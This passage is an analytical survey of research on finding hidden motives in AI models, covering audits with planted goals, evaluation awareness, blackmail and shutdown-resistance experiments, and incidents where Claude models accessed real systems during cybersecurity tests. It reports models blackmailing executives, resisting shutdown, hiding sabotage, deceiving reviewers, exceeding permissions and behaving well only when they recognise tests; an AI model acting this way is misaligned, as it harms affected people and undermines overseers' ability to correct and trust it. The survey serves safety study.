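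Overseers can't count on the deterrence that restrains many employees, because a model can't go to prison or lose its salary. On the other hand, kidnappers can't threaten a model's family, and a foreign intelligence service can't offer to pay its debts. But outsiders may not need threats or bribes if they can get the model to read a document containing false instructions.

The recommendations of Pistillo and colleagues mostly still apply despite these differences. They want agencies to test each model in the job it will do, monitor it while it is in use, and add controls that would prevent harm even if the testing and monitoring failed. They also want agencies to specify in advance which behaviour would lead them to revoke a model's access. Hasan's superiors might have acted sooner under a rule like that. Suspending Hasan would have removed only one psychiatrist from the army, but an agency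 that disqualifies a model may have to switch off every copy on the same day. An agency will be more tempted to explain away warning signs the more work it has given the model.

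## Whether a hidden motive can be found by testing a model

Before an agency gives a model access to its files, it can test whether the model has a hidden motive to act against its overseers. Alignment arguments depend on tests like this. Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden motive, and a test flags 80% of those models and 5% of the rest. A model that passes has about a 0.2% chance of having the motive, down from 1%, while a flagged model has about a 14% chance. Most flags are false alarms, as with the polygraph, but the assessor cares more about the models that pass, because those are the ones people will use.

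If the test flags a share *s* of the models with the motive and a share *f* of the others, a pass multiplies the odds of a hidden motive by

(1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*).

In the example this is 0.2/0.95, or about a fifth. Now suppose that a model with the motive recognises the test and behaves as an honest model would. The test then flags it only 5% of the time, so the fraction becomes 1 and a pass leaves the chance of a motive at 1%. The assessor would learn nothing about the motive from a pass, even after months of work on hundreds of scenarios.

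| Share of hidden-motive models that recognise the test | Share the test flags | Chance of a hidden motive after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.2% |
| Half | 42.5% | 0.6% |
| Nine in ten | 12.5% | 0.9% |
| All | 5% | 1% |

More tests help only with models that don't recognise them as tests. If half of the models with hidden motives recognise every test, then however many tests a model passes, the chance that it has a hidden motive can't fall below about 0.5%.

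These numbers are invented. To find the real value of *s*, researchers need models that they know have something to hide, so they usually make such models themselves.

### Audits of models with planted goals

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model on documents about what supposedly earns high scores from reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and the model began to behave accordingly. To try to uncover what it had learned, they also had it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, since it might have learned to withhold that information only in its own replies.

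*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger successor. The researchers made 56 models from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Half of the models learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half from 40,000 documents that described it. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using a milder method for some and a more effective one for others.

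An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The success rate was 35.5% with ordinary chat and rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used another model to write many different passages of plain text for the audited model to continue.

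Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents. The tool helped much less with models that had learned it from demonstrations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the more effective training against confessing.

Tools for looking inside the models were disappointing. On document-trained models with the milder training against confessing, they raised the average success rate only from 40.2% to 46.9%. One tool, meant to push a model's internal activity towards honesty, lowered success across all the models from 35.5% to 22.3%. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tried them separately but gave the agent little help. The agent might use them too little, miss the useful results, or draw the wrong conclusion from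 them.

If the test in the opening example flagged 35.5% of hidden-motive models, a pass would lower the chance of a motive only from 1% to about 0.7%. If it flagged 58%, a pass would lower the chance to about 0.4%. The comparison is rough. The agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses, which made its task easier, but a developer auditing an important new model would use a stronger investigator and give it more time.

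Every model in the benchmark was hiding something, so its success rates don't measure false alarms, which may be common. According to the auditor's instructions in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a model with nothing planted in it still invents a "goal" when given a prompt about having one. The invented goals are typically generic and change from one answer to the next, so the auditor can look for a goal that stays the same. If the opening test flagged 30% of models with no hidden motive instead of 5%, a pass would lower the chance of a hidden motive almost as much as before, but a failure would raise it only to 2.6%.

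### Whether planted goals resemble natural ones

Audits with planted goals are useful to an assessor only if goals that arise by accident are about as hard to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to think planted goals are easier to find. It covers 33 models, each trained for one narrow purpose. Comparing a model's internal activity before and after that training revealed the purpose, even when the model was processing unrelated text. An agent with access to the comparison was much better at identifying the purpose than agents without it.

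The traces were probably so clear because the training had taught the models only one thing. Developers train real models on many tasks at once, which should leave much weaker and more scattered traces. A developer could still compare a new model with an earlier version, but the differences would include everything else the model had learned in between. The paper recommends mixing as much unrelated material as possible into the training of such test models.

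Planted goals could also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, and a model that picked up a bad goal by accident might have had no such training. Many AuditBench models revealed their planted behaviour before they were trained to hide it.

But the AuditBench models were playing a character with a quirk, and they hid it because they had been trained to. A scheming model would hide its goal because it understood what would happen if an auditor found it, and it could adapt to kinds of questions that nobody had trained it to resist. Auditors would therefore probably find a schemer's goal less often than the success rates of these audits suggest.

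### Whether a model would use a harmful tool

Testers can also see what a model does when tempted, without searching for a particular goal. Each of the 5,874 tasks in *PropensityBench* gives an agent two simulated tools for the same job, one safe and one harmful. The instructions warn against the harmful tool and explain what damage it would do. The safe tool then returns errors that the agent did not cause, while the pressure to finish grows. That pressure might come from a deadline, a shortage of money or the chance to gain more autonomy. Because the tools are simulated, the test can measure willingness separately from ability, since even an agent that couldn't break into a server by itself can choose the tool for doing so.

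Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest propensity to choose the harmful tool, at 79.0% under pressure. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names, even though the tools did the same things and came with the same warnings. Much of o4-mini's apparent restraint must have been a reaction to alarming names, and an assessor who had seen only the lower figure would have thought much better of the model.

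A high score in these tests is good evidence that an agent will break rules to get a job done, which is closer to what criminologists call low self-control than to hostility. The researchers assume the agent wants to complete its task and isn't malicious. A low score is weak evidence against scheming, because a malicious agent would easily see that it should behave well when a tool carries a warning.

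### Whom a model is trying to please

A reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader (the automated process that scores its work in training) rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing what the model believes about the grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

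They start with two copies of a model. One copy trains on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader prefers one style of programming and users prefer another. The other copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped. Both then do ordinary programming tasks. If *R* is how often a copy uses a given style, the basic measure is

*R*(grader prefers it, users don't) − *R*(users prefer it, grader doesn't).

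A large positive result means the model sides with the grader. The researchers mostly convert the rates to log-odds before subtracting, because a style that is already very common can't become much more common.

An earlier version of the method changed the model's beliefs about only one party, and it didn't work. In one case, researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law favoured a certain style. The model concluded that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. Making the model believe that two parties disagree removes this ambiguity. Training the beliefs into the model, instead of stating them in the prompt, also makes it less likely to recognise a test.

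Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one task, the model has promised its supervisor to be honest but has to break the promise to finish the job. A late version broke it 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished work, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. The documents changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 68 in the late version and about 2 in the early one.

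This motive arose during training meant to make the model more capable, without anyone planting it, so the main objection to audits of planted goals doesn't apply. The result also shows that good behaviour can mislead, since an assessor who examined only the 9% copy might have called it fairly honest.

Like Mallen and Shlegeris's method, this one can't tell a reward-seeker from a schemer. It also requires retraining the model, which most outsiders can't do. A model may still recognise the final task as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A model that reasons this way would look well-intentioned because it was seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues chose such transcripts as illustrations, so the transcripts don't indicate how often this happens.

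### Models that recognise tests

According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Needham and colleagues introduced the term "evaluation awareness" in 2025 and showed that leading models can tell records of tests from records that resemble real use. This ability spoils a test only if it changes how the model behaves.

A study by Schoen and colleagues from the same year shows how hard it can be to tell whether that has happened. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo and OpenAI tried a kind of training meant to stop models from covertly pursuing their own goals. Covert behaviour fell sharply, though not to zero. But the models also got better at recognising the tests, which could have caused part of the drop.

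For example, suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 60% of tests, testers measure a misbehaviour rate of 4%. If training then raises its recognition rate to 90% and changes nothing else, the measured rate drops to 1%. The training appears to have removed three-quarters of the bad behaviour, but the model still misbehaves 10% of the time in real use.

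Real anti-scheming training presumably does some of each. Højmark and colleagues report that the training in the study carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training. Such a model may have learned what graders wanted in particular settings while its preferences stayed the same.

Researchers can try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. Hua and colleagues reported in 2025 that altering a model's internal activity could weaken its evaluation-aware behaviour and bring its responses closer to those it gives in deployment. An assessor using this method has to be sure that it changes only the model's belief about the test and not its inclination to misbehave.

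Evaluation awareness has affected what outside testers are willing to conclude. The table shows some of Apollo Research's findings for models released in 2026.

| Model | Month | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Apollo declined to give a formal assessment |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March | Low rates of covert deception, sandbagging and sabotage, comparable to two earlier models |
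| GPT-5.5 | April | No evidence of substantially higher risk from scheming than in comparison models |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | May | The highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | No evidence of substantially higher risk from scheming than in comparison models |

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes what is evidently the Opus 4.6 case. The tester declined because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Declining was probably the right decision, but it left Anthropic without evidence it might have wanted. The results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are reassuring mainly if the comparison models were safe. If the older models also recognised the tests, finding that a new one looks no worse adds little reassurance.

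Even deciding whether a model has recognised a test can be difficult. OpenAI found that by the end of one stage of training, a model sometimes reasoned so elaborately about tests and graders that researchers struggled to say whether it thought it was in an alignment test. OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning metagaming. A model can also recognise a test but misjudge what it rewards. For example, it might realise that testers are checking its alignment but wrongly conclude that they want it to follow every instruction, and so carry out a dangerous one it should have refused. Evaluation awareness can therefore cause false alarms as well as hide real problems.

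By September 2026, OpenAI's tests had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and the model had more control over what appeared there. An assessor would expect to see both changes in a model that had become safer and happened to write less revealing reasoning, but also in one that had become better at hiding its motives.

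### GLM-5.3 and reasoning about training

A model that recognises a test can hide a motive until the test is over. Training might still remove the motive, so to keep it, the model would also have to consider how its current behaviour will affect the way training changes the model. In October 2026, Apollo Research found a model doing this.

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe reading records of routine tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. They noticed that it occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape later models. For example, it reasoned that if it did something misaligned now, training could reinforce the act and make similar ones more likely. It sometimes also considered what kind of agent to be when deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman had not tried to elicit this reasoning,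 and the tasks didn't mention training or future models.

In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to think it was protecting goals its developers would approve of. The worry is that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect them from being changed by training, as the schemers in Carlsmith's report would. The examples show that a model can take one of the necessary steps unprompted, but they don't show a model taking it to protect a bad goal.

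Even the benign version should bother overseers a little. If a model chooses its behaviour partly for the effect on its own training, it influences what it becomes, and its overseers may not know. If they later decide that one of its "good" goals was a mistake, they might find that goal harder to change.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during training. If so, a model that starts by working out what graders want could end up working out what training will do to it, even if it had no hidden motive at the outset. They want researchers to look for this reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model, and they urge developers who find it to disclose it publicly. Both suggestions make sense, but they work only while models write such reasoning down. Apollo would not have noticed it in a model that reasoned silently.

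### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. By shelving it, OpenAI gave up a model that people expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), who relays a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

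OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block the use of Astra and similar models, even inside the company. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment training and thresholds.

OpenAI's decision contrasts with Google's on Gemini 3 Pro. Google tolerated evidence of strategic deception in that model because it thought the model was too poor at stealth to do severe harm. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable model, because of how it behaved. OpenAI didn't need to establish whether the model had a hidden goal or was only too eager to finish its work, since an agent that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is unfit for release either way.

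Failing a test is also easier to interpret than passing one. A model that recognises a test and wants to pass it will try not to visibly deceive the testers. Evaluation awareness therefore gives little reason to dismiss what OpenAI saw, unless the model misjudged what the testers wanted.

A pass by the next version will be harder to interpret. If OpenAI trains that version on situations like the ones GPT-6.1 Astra failed, it may pass because it has become more honest or because it has learned what the tests look like. Suppose that in the opening example such training cuts the share of hidden-motive models the test flags from 80% to 40%, without removing any model's motive. A pass would then lower the chance of a hidden motive to about 0.6% instead of 0.2%. A developer can limit the problem by keeping some tests out of training and running them only at the end, provided they don't look much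 like the tests the model has already seen.

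## What a harmful act shows about the motive behind it

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra without knowing why it had deceived people. But someone who wants to fix such a model or predict how it will behave in another job needs to know the reason. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that overlooks a harm needs different safeguards from one that sees the harm and goes ahead.

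An act is evidence for one motive over another only if one of them makes the act more likely. Suppose an agent blocks its own shutdown halfway through a job. It might want to survive, or it might only want to finish the job. Seeing the act multiplies the odds of the survival motive, relative to the other, by

P(act | wants to survive) / P(act | wants to finish the job).

If those probabilities are 90% and 80%, the odds hardly change. But if the agent had already finished the job, the second probability might be only 2%, and the same act would multiply the odds in favor of the survival motive by 45. These numbers are invented, but they show why researchers look for situations in which different motives would lead to different acts.

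### Blackmail with and without a goal

Lynch's earlier study with Anthropic, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), varied the motive directly. It tested 16 models as email agents in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers could give the model a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, a threat of replacement, both, or neither.

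Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that when the models faced both a threat of replacement and a goal conflict, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When they faced only the threat, most models still used blackmail, even though the emails said the replacement would have the same goals. In a separate scenario with only the goal conflict, every model leaked confidential documents at least some of the time. With neither the threat nor the conflict, the models almost always behaved.

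Either pressure alone was enough to cause harm. Blackmail in response to the threat alone looks like self-preservation, but the models' written reasoning was more mixed. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others wrote that they had served the company well, so replacing them must be a mistake, or that an executive who was having an affair couldn't be trusted about the new system. The researchers suspected a combination of causes.

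Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether the talk of survival made any difference. From each of four open reasoning models, they took 20 written chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model continue from that point 100 times. If the same idea came back later, they removed it again. Their measure of an idea's importance was

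*D*(outcomes without the idea ‖ outcomes with it),

where *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For statements about self-preservation it was about 0.001 to 0.003. The larger figure is roughly what a change from 50% to 54% in the chance of blackmail would produce. Sentences that set out the plan mattered more. Macar and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly rationalising when they wrote about survival. But removing a sentence doesn't remove a disposition, and a model might prefer to survive without needing to write it down.

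When Anthropic had Opus 4 first consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it took to be real and 6.5% of those it took to be tests, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Opus 4 AI Blackmail Behavior Varies by Deployment Scenario* (2025). This counts against the idea that the model was only playing a part in an obvious fiction, since it would then have had more reason to blackmail in runs it took to be tests.

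The comparison isn't a proper experiment, though, because the categories depend on what the model stated in its reasoning, according to Anthropic's description, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. A model already inclined towards blackmail may also be more likely to write that the situation is real.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a more direct test on a version of Qwen3.6-27B. The model resorted to blackmail in 13 of 120 runs with the original prompt. With an added statement that the deployment was real, it did so in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 runs, depending on where in the prompt the statement appeared. These differences are too small to show a clear effect. But the model had seldom remarked that it was in a test even without the statement, so the statement had little doubt to remove.

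Models also differ greatly in how they respond to the same pressures. In *TrustMI* (2026), six open models faced the blackmail scenario with an explicit goal and a threat of replacement. Qwen 3.5 27B took the harmful action in 76% of runs, and the other five never did. Adjusting an internal control designed to change how much Qwen trusted its user moved its rate between 8% and 92%. The samples were small, but a difference that large means a scenario's pressures don't determine the act on their own.

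### Whether models resisted shutdown to survive

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an experiment that seemed to show a survival motive more directly. It gave 13 models a series of maths problems and, partway through, warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

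Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, offered a simpler explanation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They noticed that the models had two conflicting instructions, to solve all the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop them from doing so. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and changed the instructions step by step.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro's instructions said | Complied at once |
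|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Solve the problems, then shut down afterwards | 100% |

The last two rows are the most informative, because a model that wanted to survive should have resisted most when it faced being wiped, and should have resisted both before and after finishing the problems. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions. The 7% in the first row overstates the resistance, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to save work.

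Gemini's written reasoning supported their explanation. When it failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of these cases, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. In the comments on the post, one of the pair compared this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game might assume the challenge is to get around the warning.

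Palisade had meanwhile tried clearer instructions, with less success. Asking the models to comply reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own test and found that it worked less well than theirs.

Palisade's researchers also answered that they had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and agreed that a drive to complete tasks explained much of the behaviour. They added that someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, so finding one doesn't show that the behaviour was unimportant.

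The two sides therefore mostly agree about the motive but disagree about how reassuring it is. One commenter argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish a task is doing exactly what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, even if it has no lasting wish to survive. The commenter also said that overseers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance. One of the pair replied that a model that takes its goals from its instructions is much safer than one with goals of its own, because its overseers can instruct it to put their authority first.

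Thorstad is right to doubt that the results support predictions of catastrophe. The experiment involved one kind of task and no serious harm, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from a single model. But overseers will not always have written perfect instructions before they need to stop an agent, and a model that ignores imperfect ones is still a problem.

### Lessons from research on apes

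*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that researchers are too quick to see scheming in acts like these. It compares the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated demand for an orange, and that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

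Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on AI. People often retell a story in which GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him about being blind, but a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing. A study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, but these might just have been bad moves. In some studies of sandbagging, researchers instructed the models to underperform, so the results may show only that models follow instructions.

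They also object to frightening cover stories. A model that wavers between finishing its task and shutting down sounds dangerous, though its behaviour may be much the same as that of a model that wavers between two desserts after contradictory instructions. They warn against words such as "pretending" for a system that can take on many roles, just as an actor who plays a gangster convincingly isn't revealing a wish to hurt people.

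Anthropic's researchers defend their blackmail study as an existence proof. They wanted to know whether a safety-trained model would ever do something so harmful without being told to, and one clear case is enough to show that, however contrived. Nolan reports that Anthropic acknowledged deliberately leaving the models few options. Summerfield and colleagues accept that single cases can draw attention to a risk, but a single act doesn't establish the motive behind it. A tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may have cheated or made a mistake, and only a pattern of calls can show which.

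Both positions are reasonable because they are about different questions. The blackmail study shows that the training could fail, but not how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. It also had the control conditions that Summerfield and colleagues ask for, which makes it better evidence than an anecdote.

A harder objection is that motive may not matter if a model is capable of scheming. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a model that can scheme but isn't inclined to is a much smaller risk, since people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is true if the model complies reliably, but several of the incidents described below involved models that followed their instructions too single-mindedly and ignored considerations the instructions left out.

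In their 2026 follow-up, Lynch and colleagues addressed some of the criticism by running the same scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. In this scenario, a research agent finds records showing that it objected to an experiment on ethical grounds and that the project lead overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. The other 11 models also interfered often, but hid it in only 1 of their 220 runs.

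In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues examine most closely, Gemini 3.1 Pro considered acting openly but rejected the idea because the team would restart the work. That reasoning is hard to explain as an honest mistake. But Gemini's objection to the work came from the scenario, and the researchers had searched for a situation that would produce such behaviour. The transcript is fairly good evidence that Gemini would act secretly on an objection, but much weaker evidence that it would form one on its own.

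### Four incidents in cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic looked for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had accessed Hugging Face's infrastructure in testing. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January.

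In all four, Claude had to find a piece of secret information in a fictional organisation's computer system. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but because of a configuration error it could reach the internet. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic first said that Claude had treated the real systems "as part of the exercise", which made the incidents look like operational failures. By September, Anthropic had concluded that this explanation relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It instead attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

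In both explanations, the models' motive is to complete the exercise. The explanations differ on what the models knew, which was also the disputed issue in *R. v. Lewis*, the exploding kettle case.

| Model | What it wrote about the real systems | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated | It continued until the session timed out |
| Internal research model | They belonged to a replica of the internet | It stopped after recognising a real company |
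| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | It stopped when the system no longer responded |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise | It continued until it ran out of computing budget, after trying repeatedly to abandon the task |

Anthropic first read the models' reasoning. Mythos 5 described the results of 72% of its actions as belonging to a simulation, and clearly recognised only 1% as signs of the real internet. Anthropic then showed the same results, one at a time and without context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% came from real systems. So the model could recognise the evidence, but failed to do so during the task. The gap was smaller for the internal research model, which recognised 31% as real in the original run and 66% out of context.

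Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to a harmful plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers, but this later fell almost to zero. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic promised that its operators wouldn't read the answer. When it admitted a risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

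These answers make an innocent misunderstanding less likely, but they depend on how the question is worded. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it had permission to access the real company's system. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that nobody had.

Anthropic used resampling to test what the models' actions depended on. It edited the evidence at a chosen point in a transcript, let the model continue from there, and checked whether it still took the harmful action. Stronger signs that a system was real made Mythos 5 much more likely to write that the system might be real (the rate rose from about 11% to 88% at one such point), but did not significantly change how often it took the harmful action. Only a direct statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated alternative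 in 22% of runs.

This is the best evidence for calling Mythos 5 reckless, because it mostly stopped when it was certain to harm real people but not when there was only a substantial risk. Opus 4.7, by contrast, already believed the company was real, so further evidence hardly changed its behaviour. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited reruns and 67% of those with the extra evidence. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions were less harmful. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero. The two models had done similar things, but Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission.

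The effect of an instruction also wore off quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder to stay within the task was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's momentum influenced how it interpreted new evidence.

Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for differences between what the models wrote and what they represented internally. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, one tool produced a description suggesting that the surroundings were real. That tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express.

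Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. Resampling seems more useful here for judging motive, because it doesn't require the model to know or report why it acted. But the reruns begin partway through a transcript, so a model may keep misbehaving partly because the earlier text shows it doing so.

Anthropic was also investigating its own products, so it signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR would have access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

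### Repeating the incidents in simulation

To test whether other models would behave the same way, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside its limits. Over 150 runs, it counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside organisation's system.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave a restricted environment, in a separate test |
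|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The separate test used ordinary software and data tasks, so the problem wasn't limited to cybersecurity. The newer models did better in both tests, but a rate of about 30% is still high for actions this harmful.

The rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour. They also leave the motive unclear, because whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, it had first written, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A model that causes harm only in simulations may be safe, but only if it can reliably tell when a situation is real, which Mythos 5 had failed to do.

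### Harm without a hostile goal

Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents that a model had any goal beyond its task, worked with other agents or tried to hide its actions. A scheming model would have had good reason to hide them, so this openness counts against scheming. The incidents still harmed the organisations, one of which lost user data that Opus 4.7 deleted.

Anthropic also tested a simplified version of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. None of its production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. A learned habit of getting a high score by any available route may therefore be enough to lead a model to carry out such an attack, without any hostility towards its overseers or Hugging Face. The test doesn't establish what drove OpenAI's models, which had different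 training and faced a harder version of the problem.

The UK AI Security Institute's incident, which also involved Mythos 5, may be harder to explain as tunnel vision. Anthropic's simulated exercise included behaviour from that incident and tested, among other things, whether a model would deceive people reviewing its code. Deception requires some attention to what other people believe. But an agent can deceive a reviewer only because the reviewer could keep it from finishing its task.

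The same uncertainty affects incidents outside tests. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its code. They write that it did so to coerce him into changing his mind. That is plausible, but a person who did the same thing might have acted out of spite, and nobody can rerun the episode with the motive changed. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has counted 698 incidents related to scheming. Such a count can show that misbehaviour occurs in real use, but sorting the incidents by motive would take the kind of work Anthropic did on four cases.

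Judging by motive failed in the Anthropic incidents. An assessor looking for hidden hostile goals would have found none, because the fault was closer to low self-control, and Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this serious. Judging by opportunity also failed, because the people running the tests believed the models couldn't reach the internet. A correctly isolated environment would have prevented all four incidents, regardless of the models' motives.

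Giving an agent an acceptable way to stop might also have helped. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its impossible task, but an error in the test software kept it running. When Anthropic reran the internal research model's transcript and offered the model a way to end the task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone.

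Developers can train models to stop in such situations by giving them impossible tasks and rewarding them only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early exercises of this kind and one without. Employees found the version without them more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

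## Whether inability can be measured and how long it lasts

Someone who judges an agent by its capability needs a reliable way to show that it lacks some ability, but she doesn't need to know whether it blocked its own shutdown to survive or to finish a job. Tests can show inability only indirectly. If a model completes a task without cheating, it has the skill. If it fails, it may lack the skill, it may have held back, or the testers may have failed to bring the skill out.

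### When testers miss an ability

Under-elicitation happens when testers fail to draw out what a model can do. They might word a task badly, leave out a useful tool or stop the model too soon. This can happen even when the model is honest, and short deadlines make it more likely. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days when it assessed the model's ability to do AI research, and it ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on what it knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. People who use a model after its release have much longer to work out how to get more from it.

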